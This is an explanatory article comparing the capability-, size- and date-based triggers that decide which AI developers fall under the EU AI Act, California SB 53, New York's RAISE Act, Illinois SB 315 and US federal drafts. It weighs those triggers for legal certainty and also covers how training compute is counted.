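# Capability, size and date triggers in AI law: how much legal certainty each one gives

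## What is a regulatory trigger, and what does legal certainty require of it?

A regulatory trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty start to apply to a product or company. US banks, for example, must report transactions above $10,000, so the size of the transaction is the trigger. AI laws need triggers because legislators want to put heavy safety duties only on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, often called frontier models. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all make a distinction of this kind. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), gave the usual justification, which is that policy should be proportionate and narrowly applied, and that thresholds help to make it so.

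A regulatory trigger determines who must comply with a duty, which is a separate question from what the duty requires. A law can define either one precisely and leave the other vague.

### Three families of trigger

A capability-based trigger depends on what a model can do, as shown by tests or judged by an official. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

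A size-based trigger depends on a quantity, such as the computation used to train a model, the cost of training it, or the developer's revenue. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report to the federal government on models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

A date-based trigger depends only on the calendar. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained one. On January 1, 2027, a figure chosen by a state agency would have replaced the bill's own computing threshold. If the agency had adopted no regulation by then, the original threshold would have stayed in force until it did.

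### Training compute and capability evaluation

Developers train a model by running it over a very large body of data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. Third Way, in *What Are Frontier AI Models*, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has traveled. The car comparison helps distinguish FLOP from FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works and corresponds to the car's speed.

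Compute is simple to calculate. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. Together the chips carry out 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act, after about 29 days, and 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the US state laws, after about 290 days. Deciding what to count is harder, because developers also spend compute on test runs and on refining a finished model.

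Legislators care about this number because more training compute tends to produce a more capable model. A model's measured error falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, but its ability to do particular tasks improves less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute therefore predicts a model's general capability reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to when the model will acquire a given skill.

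A capability evaluation is one or more tests meant to show directly what a model can do. The two main types are benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. MMLU, a well-known early example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In red-teaming, people attack the model from many angles to find flaws and dangerous uses. Evaluations measure the abilities legislators fear more directly than compute does, but a developer can run them reliably only on a model that already exists. Although a good result proves that a model has an ability, a bad result does not prove that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

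Legislators worry about harm, which size and capability triggers measure only indirectly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on the Institute for Law & AI's site, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

### Legal certainty in EU and US law

Legal certainty is the degree to which those bound by a rule can foresee whether and how it applies to them. European and American courts both protect it, in different forms. If a company cannot tell whether a law applies to it, it may spend money on duties it does not have, or break the law unintentionally and face penalties. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that this uncertainty also harms the public through weaker compliance, more expensive enforcement, less protection and more lawsuits over who is in scope.

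Legal certainty is a general principle of EU law, so courts can test legislation itself against it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, restated the principle in *Hungary v Parliament and Council* (2022). Rules must be clear and precise, and their application must be foreseeable for those subject to them, especially where the consequences may be adverse. People must be able to "ascertain unequivocally their rights and obligations" and act accordingly.

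Hungary challenged a regulation that lets the EU withhold budget money from member states over breaches of the rule of law, arguing that "the rule of law" was too abstract a notion to carry such consequences. The Court disagreed. It held that a legislature may use an abstract legal notion, because it cannot list in advance every situation that will arise. A legislature may also leave discretion to officials if it defines clearly enough how far that discretion goes and how they are to use it. Earlier case law had given "the rule of law" content, and the regulation required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to work from evidence, objectively and under judicial review. An AI trigger that rests on an official's judgment can satisfy legal certainty on the same terms, though "high-impact capabilities" has no comparable case law behind it.

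An exact rule can also fail the test if it is not kept up to date. In Case C-143/93 (1996), the Court of Justice dealt with a customs regulation that classified goods by reference to a subheading in the common tariff. A significantly different nomenclature had replaced that tariff, but the Commission had not amended the regulation. The Court held that the regulation could not apply to imports after January 1, 1988, because traders could no longer work out its precise scope. It is hard to predict how strictly the Court will apply the test in a new field, because *Legal Certainty in Tax and Customs Judgments of the Court of Justice*, an article in EC Tax Review, finds inconsistencies in the case law even in those two areas, where legal certainty matters most.

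In US law, the constitutional guarantee of due process similarly requires fair notice of what the law demands. The US Supreme Court named two concerns behind this requirement in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2012). Regulated parties should know what the law requires so that they can act accordingly, and enforcers need enough guidance not to act arbitrarily. The broadcasters won because the regulator had tightened its policy on brief indecency after their programs aired and then applied the new policy to them.

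Both doctrines set a minimum standard. A court asks whether a law is too unclear to stand, or to apply to the party before it, and a law can pass that test while those subject to it still spend months guessing. For anyone choosing between triggers, it is more useful to ask how much guessing each one leaves.

### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 100 kilometers per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Legal theorists have argued for decades over when each is better. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the most influential economic treatment, distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while whoever applies a standard gives it content afterwards. Either can be simple or detailed. A list of forty tests with a pass mark for each would be a complicated rule, and "high-impact capabilities" is a short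 standard. Capability-based triggers can therefore be rules, but they are usually standards because nobody has yet settled which tests and pass marks to use.

Executive Order 14110 used both a standard and a rule for the same category of model. Its main definition, the standard, covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The order told the Department of Commerce to turn this definition into technical conditions. Until the department did so, the rule, the 10^26 figure, applied instead.

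Kaplow's argument about which form to choose turns on cost. A rule costs more to write, since somebody has to do the research and settle the content in advance. A standard costs more to live with, because every person who wants to obey it has to predict what a court or an official will later decide, and the court or official then has to decide it. Let D be the extra cost of writing the rule, s the amount it saves each time somebody applies it, and n the number of times that happens. The rule is the cheaper choice when

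n × s > D.

If a rule cost $2 million more to prepare than a standard but saved $100,000 in advice and argument each time it was used, it would break even at the twentieth use. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often and in much the same form, like driving or filing a tax return, while standards suit rare and varied ones.

Frontier AI looks like a rare case. *Regulating the AI Frontier* (Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, 2023) noted that a small number of companies run the data centers in which developers train such models. With n this low, Kaplow's account favors a standard, because writing an elaborate rule for a handful of well-advised companies is a poor use of a legislature's time. The case for a standard is stronger when the technology is changing, because lawmakers incur D again whenever the rule goes out of date.

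The conclusion is weaker, however, for triggers than for other parts of a law. Even companies and universities that a trigger leaves out must check whether it covers them, so more of them have to apply the trigger than turn out to be in scope. The saving per use can also be large. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million, and a company about to spend that much will pay a good deal to know which duties come with it. D also varies widely between triggers. A date takes almost no work to write. A compute figure takes little work once another government has picked one, and 10^26 passed from the executive order into SB 1047 and then into the state laws. A capability rule takes far more work, since someone must choose the tests, set the scores and revise both as models improve. On Kaplow's reasoning, one would expect legislators to write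 dates and sizes as rules and leave capabilities as a standard, which is more or less what they have done.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, reach a similar view of frontier AI by a different route. They advise regulators to begin mostly with high-level principles, supervise closely how developers meet them, and move toward specific rules as knowledge grows. One assumption they list is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is plausible for the largest laboratories but much less so for a smaller company near the threshold that is trying to find out whether it is a frontier developer at all. Their case for starting with vague requirements concerns the content of safety duties, and it does not easily extend to the question of who has those duties.

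### Four tests

Four tests are enough to compare the triggers. The first to arise is foreseeability, which is whether a developer can tell that a duty will apply before it commits its money. Developers estimate training compute when they plan a run, so they can usually predict whether they will cross a compute threshold. But they learn what a model can do only after they have built it.

Provability for the authority means that a regulator enforcing a duty can show that the trigger was met, even if the company denies it. Cloud providers bill their customers by chip-hours, so a record of compute may exist outside the developer's files. Capability results depend on who ran the test, how they ran it and how much access they had to the model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that even a small difference in results could decide whether a model is in scope.

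Room for official discretion is how much judgment officials can use in deciding whether a fact triggers a duty. A date leaves none, while a designation, in which an official names a particular model or company, can leave a great deal. When it does, the Court of Justice's condition that the law must define the scope of that discretion becomes important.

Exposure to litigation concerns what a company can contest in court. It might dispute a measurement, an official's judgment based on that measurement, or the official's power to define the term. Until the court rules, nobody can be sure whether the duty applies.

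A trigger can pass one of these tests and fail another. A company that has received a designation letter knows that the rules apply to it, and this is no longer hard to prove, but the day before the letter arrived it may have had no idea whether they would.

### Certainty and accuracy

A trigger is accurate if the models it catches are the ones lawmakers are worried about. Accuracy must be judged separately from whether the trigger is easy to foresee, easy to prove and free of discretion. A law that put safety duties on every developer whose name begins with A would meet those three criteria, but it would be absurd because a developer's name has no bearing on whether its models are a concern.

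US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s and early 2000s show that a threshold can be easy to check and still stop separating supercomputers from ordinary computers. The controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations per second it could in theory perform, which a manufacturer could check. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming the American computer industry, and the measure itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years. The Institute for Law & AI warns that discrete, quantitative thresholds for AI are particularly prone to becoming obsolete in the same way.

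A size-based trigger can also fail to cover dangerous models from the first day. Researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Specialized scientific models like this can need very little training compute, so they fall below a threshold designed for large general-purpose models.

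Part of the trouble is that "frontier" can mean either models at or beyond the current cutting edge or models above a certain level of risk, a distinction drawn by Toner and Fist. The cutting edge moves every few months, whereas a level of risk may stay fixed while more and more models exceed it. The EU AI Act ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models, and the Center for Data Innovation approves of this because it keeps the category small and current without a fixed figure. But this kind of definition reduces legal certainty, because a developer's legal position depends partly on what its competitors have built, including models they have not yet released.

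Certainty can even make a trigger less accurate, because people can plan around a threshold they can see. The $10,000 reporting rule for US banks led many individuals and businesses to split large transactions into smaller ones, and Toner and Fist expected AI developers to find similarly creative ways of accounting for compute if heavy obligations depended on it.

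## What do the laws in force tie their duties to?

The EU AI Act, the three state laws and the leading federal proposals all use training compute to identify the developers with special safety duties, but they give it different legal weight. In the American texts, a general-purpose model becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities. The EU Act defines its category by level of capability, and passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has reached that level. Unlike the EU Act, the American texts also use the developer's revenue to decide who has the heavier duties.

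The table follows the legal texts. For SB 53, it uses *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. For New York and Illinois, it uses the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both acts take effect on January 1, 2027. The last row comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that has no legal force.

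| Law | Trigger | Event that starts the duties | Duties on every developer in scope | Extra duties on the upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(64) and 51, Annex XIII | Upper tier: high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Placing the model on the EU market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that it will | For all general-purpose models, frontier or not: technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | Model evaluation, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity |
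| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations. Upper tier: also over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, affiliates included | Starting a training run meant to pass 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer. Reports fall due on release or after an incident | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection | Frontier AI framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular summaries on internal use, anonymous channel for employees |
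| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours, no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Framework, both kinds of summary, disclosure statement, a share of the regulator's costs |
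| Illinois SB 315 | Same figures as California | Training a frontier model or starting to. Filing and reporting events as in New York | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit and an anonymous channel for employees |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | More than 10^26 operations and over $50 million in revenue. Upper tier: over $500 million | Training a frontier model or starting to, if revenue in the preceding year was high enough | Transparency report, incident reports within 15 days | Framework, audit and assessment by a licensed independent organization |

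### Capability in the EU, with compute as evidence

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". Article 51 classifies a model as a systemic-risk model if it has such capabilities, as evaluated with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic-risk model if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

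Under the second paragraph of Article 51, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and a developer that disagrees has to argue otherwise. A model trained with less, such as 8 × 10^24 FLOP, can still be a systemic-risk model if its test results match those of the leading models, so staying under the threshold gives a developer only partial assurance.

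Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it decides on a particular model. The list mixes capability with size: the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers), the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results and autonomy, its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered users. For market reach, the annex presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A model could therefore qualify largely because many companies use it.

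### The American template

The three state laws share most of their definitions word for word. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

The 10^26 figure applies only to a "foundation model", a much less exact term. It means a model trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. None of the laws contains a measure of breadth or generality. This hardly matters for a chatbot, but a company that trained a very large model only on protein data could fairly argue that the law does not apply to it.

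Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly left out the words about intention. Its definition covers a person who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so it is unclear whether a company halfway through its first such run is a frontier developer.

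The answer has little practical effect at present, because most duties apply only after a later event. The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means letting outsiders use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A company that keeps a new model for its own staff doesn't have to produce a transparency report, but if it is a large frontier developer, it must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal use, normally every three months.

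New York also limits its law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research on AI models.

### What the lower tier owes

Every frontier developer has to publish a short transparency report that gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

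Even specialists can confuse the two tiers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists transparency reports and incident reports among the duties of large frontier developers in Illinois, but the Act requires them of all frontier developers.

The confusion may be harmless, because the lower tier's duties have little enforcement behind them. New York's main penalty clause, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, covers only large frontier developers. The Illinois clause, in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and California's clause, which has a maximum of $1 million per violation, also cover only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to publish its report has broken the law, but these clauses do not allow the attorney general to fine it. For most purposes, then,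 the law applies to developers above the compute figure, but only those also above the revenue figure risk a fine.

A separate penalty in New York has a drafting flaw. The regulator can charge $1,000 a day when a required disclosure statement is missing, and the provision applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model". The Act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model". The engrossed Illinois bill contains the same phrase. A court would probably read the phrase as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

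Two hypothetical companies show how far the laws diverge. A start-up with $20 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In the EU, the law presumes this is a systemic-risk model, and the company has the full set of duties when it places the model on the market. In the three states, it has only the lower-tier duties. Under the Great American AI Act draft, it would have no duties as a frontier developer, because its revenue is below $50 million. An established company with $10 billion in revenue trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. It also has the full set of duties in the EU, but it has none in the three states if this is its largest model, however capable the model is.

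### The origin of the 10^26 figure

The number comes from Executive Order 14110, which set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The same phrase appears in all three state laws and in the federal draft. The order contained no explanation for that figure.

It also had a much lower threshold, which the states did not adopt, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Reporting for these models began at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure, in an attempt to cover small specialized models that a general compute threshold misses. The state laws therefore depend on a single number, and they cover biological risks only when a large general-purpose model poses them.

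SB 1047 already included the figure when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and state legislators used it again in SB 53 later that year.

### How performance dropped out of the trigger

Early drafts of American AI laws included tests of what a model could do, or was likely to be able to do, but legislators removed these tests one after another.

The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. It used common benchmarks to compare performance. The second test was meant to account for better training methods, which let developers reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed for a given performance fell by half each year, the bill would cover a model trained in 2027 with 1.25 × 10^25 operations,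 because it would match the 2024 standard.

This clause would have been hard to apply. A developer would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, choose among benchmarks that the bill did not name, and compare the result with a 2024 model that might not exist. The clause would also have extended to cheaper models every year, including those of companies well behind the leaders.

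The April 2024 text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also used capability as a ground for exemption. It would have relieved a developer of many duties for a covered model if the developer itself made a "positive safety determination", roughly a finding that it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. The final bill had neither this exemption nor the performance clause. It replaced the clause with a cost threshold, so a newly trained model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A separate clause covered large-scale fine-tuning of such models.

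When Newsom vetoed the bill, he was asking for more attention to capability, which the legislature had taken out of the trigger. He objected to a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

SB 53, the next attempt, began with a broader scope than it ended with. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes a version in which a company became a "large developer" by training one model with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties then extended to its other foundation models, including small ones. The developer had to explain in its safety protocol how, if at all, it excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk. Covered companies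 therefore used their own judgment of risk, rather than a compute threshold, to decide which of their models received attention.

By September the legislature had excluded every model below the compute threshold and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk. In one of the enacted law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

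New York's original bill, passed in June 2025, reached small but capable models in a different way. Distillation uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one that can do many of the same things. The bill counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the compute to make it cost more than $5 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a legal commentary, shows that this route also required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so it contained a capability test. The amended Act has no such route. A distilled model is now outside the law unless it passes 10^26 operations in its own right, even if it can do nearly everything the larger model can.

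### From the cost of a model to the revenue of a company

SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act both used the cost of training as a trigger. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports that, under the New York bill, a frontier model had to cost more than $100 million in compute, and a "large developer" had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

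The amendment of March 2026 removed the cost test from New York's RAISE Act, though law firms' summaries disagree on this. The amending bill repealed the entire old article and replaced it with a new one. The new article defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the definition includes no sum of money. The definition of a large frontier developer refers only to revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes this revenue threshold as identical to California's.

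Dropping the cost floor widened the lower tier, because computing gets cheaper. On chips that each carry out 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour the run costs about $139 million, which is above the old floor. At $1 it costs about $69 million, so the original Act would not have counted the result as a frontier model, but the amended Act counts it whatever the run costs.

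The upper tier narrowed at the same time. In California, the Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million in July 2025 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The committee's September analysis, again titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists an increase to $500 million among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with lower penalties and the removal of independent audits.

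These reasons have little to do with legal certainty. Legislators wanted to spare small companies, and to win over or quiet the bill's opponents. New York also wanted to match California. Governor Kathy Hochul did raise clarity in her memorandum on the RAISE Act, which referred to "adequate specificity". SB 53 itself addresses clarity more fully, by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year. When it does, the department must consider how early and how easily a developer could tell that it was covered, and whether an outsider could verify this.

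The July version of SB 53 addressed the same criteria to the attorney general, who could have rewritten the definition of a large developer by regulation. The final law kept the criteria but removed that power, so only the legislature can change the figures. This makes the trigger more predictable from year to year but slower to correct if it stops fitting the technology.

### The federal drafts

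The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 followed the state template but narrowed its scope. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the draft added a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers as well as large ones. A developer with annual revenue below $50 million would be outside the frontier regime entirely. Above that line, all frontier developers would publish transparency reports, but only large ones would write a framework and hire a licensed organization to audit it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

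Read literally, the federal draft's definition of an affiliate omits a subsidiary that its parent company owns directly, the most common kind. The definition covers only control "through an intermediary", whereas state law counts the revenue of companies that control one another "directly or indirectly". The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this omission, since it would let a company avoid a threshold by simplifying its structure.

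In July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a narrower bill based on the draft. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but removes the $50 million condition for ordinary frontier developers. A large frontier developer is now one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill also adds a category of very large developers, for those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defended this approach as a way to focus on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and leave start-ups alone.

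The FRONTIER Act is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026). The bill defines a frontier developer by reference to "subsection (l)" of its list of definitions, but the list has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). The reference evidently means paragraph 12, since l is the twelfth letter, and Congress could easily correct it. If the bill passed, its trigger would matter more than the states' triggers, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill is meant to displace.

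### Where the capability tests went

Capability still has legal effects in the American laws once a company is a large frontier developer. The company's framework must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The company chooses the tests and the pass marks, but all three states can fine it if it doesn't follow its own framework.

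Suppose a company's framework requires stronger security before release for any model that can give expert help with a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has this ability, the company has a legal duty to strengthen security, so a capability triggers the duty. The company can foresee the trigger better than any outsider because it wrote the trigger itself. But because each company writes its own triggers, two companies with equally capable models can have different duties under the same law.

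The FRONTIER Act would add an official's judgment to this arrangement by letting the Secretary of Commerce restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could work out from its compute records whether it could be subject to such an order, but not whether the Secretary would issue one.

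## How certain is a compute threshold?

To apply a compute threshold, a developer only has to compare its total computation with a number fixed in the law. The total is less certain than the threshold, because it is an estimate and because the laws do not fully settle which computation counts toward it.

### Estimating the total

Developers can estimate training compute from a model's design. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives the standard formula:

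training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of the American one.

The formula works well for ordinary models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25, while a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the developer should count only the active ones. If the invented model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds.

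The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their working speed and the training time. In 23 cases that Erben and colleagues compared, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer that got 8 × 10^25 from the formula, below the American threshold, could therefore get about 1.1 × 10^26 from its chip records, above the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and use their geometric mean, here about 9.5 × 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let the developer choose the method, and SB 53 does not prescribe one.

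### Deciding what to count

Suppose the developer of the invented model then spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP improving it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted according to its scores. The developer has also spent 2 × 10^25 FLOP generating synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. Together with the original training, this adds up to 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the American threshold.

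Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. These come to 8.6 × 10^25 operations, so the developer is a frontier developer only if generating the data also counts. The Act does not mention synthetic data. The developer could argue that generating data is a different activity from training on it. California could reply that the developer generated the data solely to train this model. Until a court or the legislature settles the point, a careful lawyer could not give the developer a firm answer.

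Even reinforcement learning leaves room for argument over what counts as training compute, because most of the compute can go into producing attempts instead of learning from them. In AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it about 10^11, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the learning step would leave out more than 99 percent of that compute. Erben and colleagues count both steps, because the moves depend on the state of the model in training and would be of little use to another model.

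The European Commission has the most detailed rules of any authority with power over frontier models. Under these rules, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it should count the compute used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text.

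Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a wider count because they expect developers to move work into whatever category is exempt. They would include failed branches of development and the training of other models that helped to produce the final one. They would exempt open models and data that a developer obtains for free, unless that developer released them recently, for example within the previous six months. Without that time limit, a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave its compute out of the total.

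| Activity | European Commission | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run, later reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, discarded samples included | Not mentioned | Counts | Left out if other models could use the data |
| Training a larger model whose outputs then train this one | Left out | Not mentioned | Counts | Left out |
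| Failed experiments | Left out | Not mentioned | Counts | Left out |
| Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests | Counts | Counts | Left out if it adds no capability | Counts |

In the last row, certainty conflicts with good incentives. Casper and colleagues exempt pure safety work so that a developer near the threshold has no reason to skimp on it. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety training often improves a model's abilities too, and the two effects are hard to separate. An exemption would also require someone to judge the purpose of each training run, a judgment that a compute threshold otherwise makes unnecessary.

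### Error margins and rebuttals in the EU

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, an error within the accepted margin could put the model on the wrong side of the threshold. For the invented model, a margin of this size would matter more than the dispute about synthetic data, since an estimate of 8.6 × 10^25 would then cover a range from 6 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26.

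Developers must estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, they report it to the Commission to two significant digits. If it doesn't, they must keep tracking the total, because the Commission treats everything the same developer later does to a model as part of that model's lifecycle. A model can therefore cross the threshold through updates long after its release.

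A developer that wants to rebut the resulting presumption of high-impact capabilities bears the burden of proof and must submit actual or forecast benchmark results. Safety measures don't help its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, which matters more as the threshold ages. The developer of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a good argument once the leading developers train with more than 10^26, so the outcome depends more on how officials judge the evidence than on whether the model exceeds the threshold.

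The guidelines also give a lower compute figure for deciding whether a model is a general-purpose model. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. For this purpose, developers count only the compute that directly updates the parameters. Because the figure is "indicative", a model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't qualify if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the figure does qualify if its abilities are unusually broad.

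The guidelines give the Commission's reading of the Act. They do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it has said it will follow the guidelines when it does.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies build on models they did not train. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The new model is a systemic-risk model if the original was one.

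If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company adds another 4 × 10^25, the second company takes on the EU's full duties for systemic-risk models, because it has added more than a third of the original compute (3 × 10^25). In California, the second company is probably not a frontier developer, even though the finished model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations in total, because the definition is based on the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use.

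If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model. In the example, this is a ninth of the cutoff that would apply if the original developer had published its total. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 for the modification is therefore covered unless it knows or can estimate the original figure. The Commission expects few modifications to reach these levels at present.

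### Loopholes

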